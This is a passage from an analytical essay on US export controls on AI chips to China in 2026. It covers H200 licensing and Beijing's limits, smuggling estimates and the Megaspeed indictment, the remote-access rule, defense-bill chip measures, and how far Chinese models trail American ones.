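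Another commenter replied that China's claim to Taiwan rests on ideology and public feeling, and that Beijing will pursue it with or without the H200. That seems right about the goal, but the commenter who defended the sale was mainly talking about timing. The bigger problem with the defense is that a sale that left the United States with 12 times as much new compute as China would hardly reassure a government that feared losing the race. To remove that fear, Washington would have to sell enough chips to make the two sides nearly equal, which is the outcome Sullivan and McGuire most wanted to avoid.

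The argument that trade gives China a stake in peace over Taiwan also applies to the H200, but it works only if China comes to depend on the chips, which the Chinese government spent 2026 preventing.

### Licenses without deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any chips. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026) and "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Trump had made export controls a bargaining tool.

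Chips began to arrive in noticeable numbers in August. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Their American licenses allowed up to 100,000 each. If all ten buyers had licenses that large, they could have bought a million chips in total, which is roughly the volume cap. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported that Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China.

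Nvidia beat its forecast, selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would buy 60,000 H200s at $40,000 each, the low end of the Institute for Progress's 2025 price range. The 25 percent tariff would have raised about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their selling price.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November 6, puts the number of chips waiting in storage in Hong Kong at about 600,000. At the same price, they would cost $24 billion, ten times the quarter's licensed sales, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sold by then.

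The approval had changed little by then, according to the institute's formula. With 60,000 H200s, and ignoring smuggling, the American lead in new compute drops from 31 to 28. If Beijing also released the 600,000 in Hong Kong, it would drop to about 15. The formula still uses a 2025 forecast of Chinese production, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the figures.

### Why the sale mostly wasn't made

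Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, although part of the rise may reflect higher prices for servers in general. A 25 percent tariff wouldn't have deterred buyers willing to pay close to that.

US procedure explains some of the delay in the first half of the year, but not what happened later. Brookings reported in February that security reviews were still going on, and BIS didn't clear the first ten buyers until May.

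The main obstacle was a second license, from Beijing. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase case by case. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese processors first for inference. This division made sense for Beijing because Huawei's chips were weakest at training. A small number of H200s would help Chinese laboratories where they most needed it, and Huawei would keep the customers for everything else.

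Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes an open argument in China over this choice. One camp wanted to buy the best chips available because it saw a shortage of computing power as the greatest barrier to Chinese AI. The other prioritized self-reliance. The 2026 policy gave the first camp enough chips for some training runs but left most of the market to domestic chipmakers, as the second camp preferred.

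Officials also steered the companies toward keeping most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. In practice, this meant leaving most of the chips unused, because the city doesn't have enough electricity to run them. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 765 megawatts before cooling.

Both sides of the American debate had misjudged this. The Institute for Progress correctly expected Beijing to protect demand for Chinese chips, but it also assumed that companies would buy H200s in large numbers because China had no competing product and had imposed no restrictions. It had also predicted that restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips would be short-lived. The administration expected sales to strengthen American technology in China, although Sacks was already saying in January that China was rejecting the H200. The outcome was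 closest to what Mowshowitz had considered a lucky escape, but it left the chips in Hong Kong unused for the time being. By the institute's figures, they equal about 2 percent of the American AI compute expected for 2026.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls.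 Any of this could explain the halt, as could a stockpile of chips that Beijing wouldn't let in.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia had earned from licensed Hoppers in its best quarter.

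## Smuggled chips, rented chips and Congress

Controls on shipments leave two gaps. A buyer can legally import American chips into a country such as Malaysia and then break American law by sending them on to China, which is called diversion. Or the chips can stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them over a network. This remote access was generally legal until November 2026, even for chips that nobody could legally ship to China.

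Officials need to know where each chip is to stop diversion, but controlling remote access requires knowing who is using it. Location doesn't help with remote access because the chip is where its owner said it would be.

### Estimates of smuggling

All totals for smuggled AI chips are inferred, because smugglers don't publish their sales. The best-known estimate comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS relied on indirect evidence, such as reports of individual deals, and had to allow for unreported deals.

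Allowing for undetected smuggling can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the known cases add up to 14,000 chips. If half of all smuggled chips are detected, the total is 28,000, but if only a twentieth are, it is 280,000.

At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 at the time, the median estimate of 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion. Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion. The median falls between those figures, and the top of the range comes close to $10 billion. If most of the 140,000 chips were H100s, they would match the processing power of about 185,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which is close to the low estimate of Huawei's total output in 2025.

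The Institute for Progress's smuggling scenario for 2026, in which China gets 4 percent of American output, implies about 276,000 B300s. That is twice CNAS's median number of chips but seven times as much computing power. As chips get faster, smugglers can move more computing power with the same number of chips.

### The Megaspeed case

A criminal case in New York provides a more recent figure. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, adding Shao to a case they had opened in March against people associated with the California server maker Super Micro. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), the indictment alleges a scheme to divert to China more than $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. At $40,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy at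 most 62,500 chips, and fewer after paying for the rest of each server. If the allegation is true, the bottom of CNAS's range is probably too low, although the alleged scheme may have lasted longer than the single year CNAS's estimate covers.

The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Prosecutors say that Shao used several companies as fronts to hide who was ordering the servers. They also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's own companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

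Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems for complying with US export controls. Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed as a customer since February 2025. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former Super Micro sales manager, are fugitives. Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October.

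The investigation took a long time to produce charges that mentioned Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the official account. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore says it has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there.

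Prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers, replicas of machines that had already gone to China, according to the Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, inspections that only count racks can miss smuggled servers.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would make such a trick harder. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia nearest Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

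At the speed of signals in optical fiber, a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 200 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A dummy server doesn't have the key, so it can't reply at all.

The method would fail if someone managed to copy the key out of a chip. It also produces false alarms, since a chip may not respond because it has broken down or its owner keeps it offline for security. And it can reveal a loss only after it has happened. BIS could then refuse further sales to the buyer, which would matter to a large cloud company but not to a shell company that had served its purpose.

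Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to check a chip's location. Smugglers presumably wouldn't install it, so supporters of verification want it to be compulsory. But foreign customers may suspect that a chip that reports its location can do other things too. Chinese officials raised that suspicion about the H20 after members of Congress proposed compulsory checks. A location check doesn't require a way to read a customer's data or shut the chip down, but customers can't easily confirm that those functions are absent.

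No amount of location checking would reveal that a chip in Johor was training a model for a company in Beijing.

### The rule on rented chips

American law had treated rented computing as a service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, because the customer received results, and no hardware or controlled software crossed a border.

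The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 leaves that interpretation mostly unchanged and regulates the hardware instead. A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it knows the chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Under US export rules, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

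BIS defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

The same threshold allows 758 H200s, 333 B200s or about 214 B300s. The H200s would fit in 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw about a megawatt. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that the diffusion rule singled out. But if each ran a small model that fit on one chip and handled 32 requests at a time, they could answer about 24,000 requests at once. The threshold therefore applies to operations far smaller than frontier training.

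The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. Morrison Foerster explains that a change of use can bring them under it, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back installed chips, but most operators will want newer ones, which those restrictions could block.

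The rule also affects the Gulf. It applies worldwide and depends on how the chips are used, so it seems to restore some of the limits on Chinese remote access that stopped applying to G42 when BIS exempted it from licenses in July.

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show someone. The exemption lets these companies keep serving customers abroad, and a system that suggests shoes has little obvious military use. But the same chips can also train a language model. A data centre operator can count the chips that ByteDance rents, but to check that ByteDance uses them only for TikTok's recommendations, it would need some view of the work itself. Otherwise, it would have to trust ByteDance.

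A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but this exemption doesn't apply to the rule on data centers. An American cloud company could use the exemption to import H200s into Malaysia, but it would need a license if it planned to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba.

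BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when they don't know its designer well. This addresses Huawei's reported use of shell companies to order dies from TSMC.

### Objections to the rule

Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up sites as key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS counts "linked" data centers together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Ten unconnected data centers could each rent 750 H200s to Chinese companies, 7,500 in all, and stay under the threshold.

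Splitting a large training run among unconnected sites would be slow or impossible, and connecting the sites would bring them under the rule. Inference is easier to divide because each request is separate. The rule should therefore be better at stopping Chinese companies from training large models abroad than at stopping them from running models there.

Customer identity is another weak point. Opening an account in the name of a new Singapore company is cheaper than smuggling a two-ton rack, and the operator has to work out who ultimately owns that company. BIS has few people to check the answers. CNAS found in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and monthly reports from exporters will add to that officer's workload.

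Operators pay for most of the checking. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product can be exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The new control has no such allowance, so it can apply to a server that contains one controlled chip even if every other part is foreign. Companies may also have to rewrite contracts with Chinese customers, or separate the computers that serve those customers from the rest.

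Some operators may also face trouble over past deals. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-center deals "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could fairly object if the government now treated the same conduct as a violation. Even if enforcement becomes more powerful, companies still need clear rules about what was legal at the time.

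For Southeast Asia, the rule brings back some of the ranking that made the diffusion rule unpopular. A Malaysian cloud company needs a license for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. This favors companies that already own much of the world's compute, and so adds to the concentration that critics of export controls fear. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, the possible penalties include import restrictions and further license requirements.

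Malaysia answered the accusations before the rule appeared. Its trade ministry said the country welcomed investment in data centers but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and that it was investigating whether chips had been re-exported. BIS had moved the UAE to a partner group four months earlier despite its ruling family's business ties to China, and the governments of the five countries must have found the contrast hard to ignore.

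BIS has better grounds for singling out Singapore and Malaysia than it had for giving Switzerland and Malaysia the same cap. The Megaspeed allegations concern that region, and Singapore's government has investigated a suspected route through Malaysia. The case for exempting every American company is weaker, since people associated with an American server maker are among those charged. Their alleged fraud doesn't show that an American cloud company would do the same, but a US headquarters doesn't guarantee that chips won't be diverted.

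Blocking access to rented chips also removes a safeguard, because American and allied operators can watch for some kinds of dangerous use and cut customers off. If Chinese developers move their work to Huawei chips at home, foreign operators can do neither. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* had proposed almost the opposite policy, with no chip sales to China but broad, monitored access to rented ones. The rule's defenders can reply that cutting off access is too late once a customer has trained a model and downloaded its weights. That reply is weaker for inference, where cutting off the chips also cuts off the service.

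### Who wrote it, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule narrowly, saying that existing restrictions shouldn't be easy to avoid through data centers in third countries. It mentioned national security but no danger from AI systems themselves. More unusually, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

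Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the disagreement and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. The administration evidently thought it could tighten the rule without ruining the meeting.

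Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal at Nvidia. Earlier that month, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. But BIS had asked cloud companies about rented chips as early as 2023, and both Wiley and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describe the rule as long awaited, so the scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than the decision to write it.

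### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 defense bill

The November rule is an interim regulation, and BIS can withdraw a regulation almost as quickly as it issues one. Lawmakers who wanted something more durable turned to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so a measure that might never get its own vote can become law as part of it.

The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, failed in 2025. Its supporters presented it as protection for American companies and universities waiting for chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, to remove it from 2025's defense bill. Part of the idea survived in the H200 rule of January 2026, which requires exporters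 to certify that Chinese sales won't delay American orders, but BIS can drop that condition without asking Congress.

Supporters tried again in 2026 with three other bills. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's defense bill in July. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) described the effort to include all three as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. The House passed its own version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212.

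Negotiators then had to agree on one text, which a senior House Republican released on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes all three measures. The table gives their main effects, with the 2025 bill for comparison.

| Bill | Main effect | Position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get first call on advanced chips | Dropped from the defense bill in 2025 |
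| AI Overwatch Act | Congress gains power over advanced chip exports; no Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months | In the final House text |
| Chip Security Act | Companies must track their chips | In the final House text |
| MATCH Act | Allies come under pressure to restrict more chipmaking equipment | In the final House text |

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress some of the president's power over AI chip exports. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, modeled an earlier House version on the law for foreign arms sales, which lets Congress review a sale and vote to stop it. The president can veto such a vote, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the final version works the same way, the power will be most useful for forcing a public debate about a sale.

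The 18-month ban on Blackwells would be stronger, since it needs no further vote, but it would last only until the middle of 2028 if the bill became law around the end of the year. At the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best American chip would be about twice as fast by then. A president who then sold China Blackwells would be following something close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

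The Chip Security Act deals with diversion. Senator Tom Cotton's original 2025 version required advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Reuters describes the final version more generally as requiring businesses to track their chips. A company could do that by keeping records and inspecting racks, but a location check by the chip itself would be better evidence, because the alleged dummy servers were a way to defeat records and inspections.

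The MATCH Act concerns the machines that China needs to make its own chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan already control exports of these machines, but their rules still allow some sales that American policy would prevent. Chris McGuire, who had criticized the H200 decision, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the bill. It would still ban companies from exporting to China several critical tools that use American technology and that they may now sell there. For a Dutch or Japanese manufacturer, this would work much like the foreign direct product rule.

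McGuire also said the legislation would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. This would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to abandon. The House had separately passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to bring remote access under export controls, but the Senate had not yet done so.

By December 9 neither chamber had voted on the final text. Reuters expected a House vote as soon as that week. The Senate would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it.

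### Rivalry, scandal and safety

The AI Overwatch Act had enough support to get into the Senate's bill in July, four months before the scandal, so the scandal did not prompt the proposal. But it helps explain why the package survived negotiations, unlike the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills in early December, just before leading a public hearing with Huang, whom Nvidia had rehired. The Business Times reports that new criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export rules "propelled lawmakers to back the package".

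Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The new indictment appeared less than a week later. Nvidia also delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible violations. These problems make Nvidia a much less effective lobbyist than it was in July 2025, when Huang left the White House with a promise of licenses.

Lawmakers and prosecutors publicly justified these efforts by citing rivalry with China. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, said the MATCH Act would keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China, and Lawler complained that China could "access our tech through the cloud". Prosecutors spoke of the Chinese military. AI safety hardly appears in these accounts, either as a worry about misaligned systems or as a reason to gain time for research.

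Its influence may have been less direct. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the 2025 letter against H20 sales, also campaigns for rules on AI safety. Such groups can help write a bill and recruit sponsors, then leave politicians to defend the bill on grounds of competition. But the safety case for chip controls was already familiar in 2025, when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act. Between then and December 2026, Nvidia's political standing changed far more than the safety case did.

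Even the final vote will be poor evidence of what lawmakers think about chips. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a forestry act, a water projects act and a State Department authorization, so a member may vote for it because of a shipyard or against it for reasons unrelated to China. Chip controls have support in both parties, yet *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the July vote as largely along party lines.

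The chip measures, as reported, restrict sales, track hardware and press allies to do the same. They don't require American developers to test their models or slow down if a test goes badly, so they could lengthen the American lead without committing anyone to use part of it for safety.

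## Effects on Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls predicted that Chinese AI would fall further behind American AI, while critics predicted that China would learn to manage without American chips. They can both be right, because a country can build up its own chip industry and still be short of compute for years. But the shortage supports the first view only if it affects what Chinese models can do, and China's progress on its own chips supports the second only if the controls helped cause it. The Chinese government wanted that progress long before 2022.

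### DeepSeek's cheap training run

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model on December 26, 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips than expected.

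The figure that alarmed them was about $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run and assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so the run would have taken about 57 days. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, those chips would have cost $61 million, and they were 4 percent of the roughly 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to a paper the R1 team later published in Nature. These costs are plausible for two training runs, but many people mistook them for the cost of catching up with OpenAI.

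Critics of the controls saw DeepSeek's work as proof that scarcity had made Chinese engineers ingenious. The company had worked hard to get around the H800's slow links, which a company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to do. Supporters pointed to the H800 itself. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* notes that both models relied on this chip, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Supporters could also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

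The supporters' point about the H800 is sound, but it also means that V3 shows only what a good laboratory could do under the looser 2022 rule. V3 is weak evidence about the effects of the 2023 rule, and later models are a better test, because DeepSeek could have bought V3's chips before that rule existed.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long China takes to match each American advance. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

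The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same department as BIS, uses a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) judged the model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, then put ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

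DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent or more on three public mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly separate them. On a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

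Gaps expressed as percentages have the same problem, because a small gap can mean either that two models are nearly equal or that the test is too easy for both. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October.

By summer the lag seemed to be shrinking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June, matched GPT-5.2, then six months old. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion weights. Nathan Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that the gap, which had been put at a debated six to nine months, had fallen to perhaps three to five. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s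 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who went further in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI".

Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and that its preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend. British and American government testers also found it well behind the best American models at hacking. On balance, Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026, depending on the skill.

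None of these measures shows the widening gap that Gregory Allen of CSIS expected in 2022. However, the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If American models improve faster than they used to, a Chinese model that is seven months behind is less capable relative to them than it would have been in 2023.

### Much less compute, somewhat weaker models

The chip shortage is easier to see in the size of training runs. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

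| Model | Developer | Release | Operations used in training | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
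| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Moonshot trained its best model of 2025 with a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier. The training runs of leading Chinese open-weight models hardly grew that year, while xAI's were about a hundred times as large. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max may have been an exception, at roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

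If compute were all that mattered, China would have been further behind. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which is worth two years if the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as o4-mini, which OpenAI had released only seven months before, so something other than compute made up for the remaining 17 months.

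Better engineering probably explains part of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b offers a rough comparison, since OpenAI trained it with slightly more compute than DeepSeek used for R1. Six and a half months after R1, it scored about the same, while Alibaba scored clearly higher with the same amount of compute. This suggests the best Chinese laboratories use compute efficiently, but it is weaker evidence that they learned to do so because compute was scarce. The comparison may also understate OpenAI's efficiency, since OpenAI had little reason to publish its best methods in a free model.

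Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, explains another part. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar charge about Kimi K3, accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model at large scale and switching access methods to avoid detection.

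A developer that trains its model on the answers of a leading model, a method called distillation, can stay a fixed distance behind the leader regardless of how much the leader spends. A seven-month lag could therefore persist even while chip controls reduced what Chinese laboratories could do on their own.

The United States also leads by a wide margin in estimates of total compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their machines. The paper also assigned chips to countries by location, so those that ByteDance rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Abiri's figures put the American advantage twice as high. A US-to-China ratio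 between five and ten seems reasonable for 2025. American companies were also buying far more new chips than Chinese companies, probably by an even wider margin.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC makes most of the new ones at 7 nanometers, a generation that TSMC brought into mass production in 2018. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

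Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Its 910C chip uses two, so that would make 800,000 of them. Each has a TPP of about 12,000, against nearly 56,000 for Nvidia's B300:

800,000 × 12,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 171,000 B300s

That is close to the Institute for Progress's forecast for all Chinese companies and about a fortieth of its forecast for American ones. Low yields at SMIC or a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could prevent Huawei from meeting its plan.

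China is less independent in AI chips than Huawei's current sales suggest. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's 910C in 2025, it found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both. The two million TSMC dies Huawei got through shell companies would be enough for a million 910Cs, more than it planned to produce in 2026.

Huawei's published plans suggest that losing TSMC set the company back. In September 2025 it announced that the Ascend 950, due in 2026, would perform one quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of 8,000, a third less than the 910C's. The 950's successor, due at the end of 2027, would reach 16,000, about the same as the H200 that Nvidia was selling in 2024. The chip planned for the end of 2028 would reach 32,000, less than Nvidia's B200.

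Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system and used 3.9 times as much electricity. China has ample electricity, so it can tolerate the higher power use, but the method also requires more dies, which SMIC finds hard to make.

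Chinese chip production is growing, and Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, reportedly used no Nvidia chips for GLM-5. So far, though, China is only partly independent of US chips, and its production volume is low. The critics' prediction seems more likely to come true in the 2030s, when Huawei's output could be much larger, than in the years when Amodei expected AI to matter most.

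### Chinese laboratories on the shortage

Chinese developers have kept complaining about a shortage of compute since Liang's interview. In its report on V3.2 in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its smaller training budget, and said it would use more compute next time. A month later Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American laboratories could devote enormous amounts of compute to research, while serving customers took up most of his team's.

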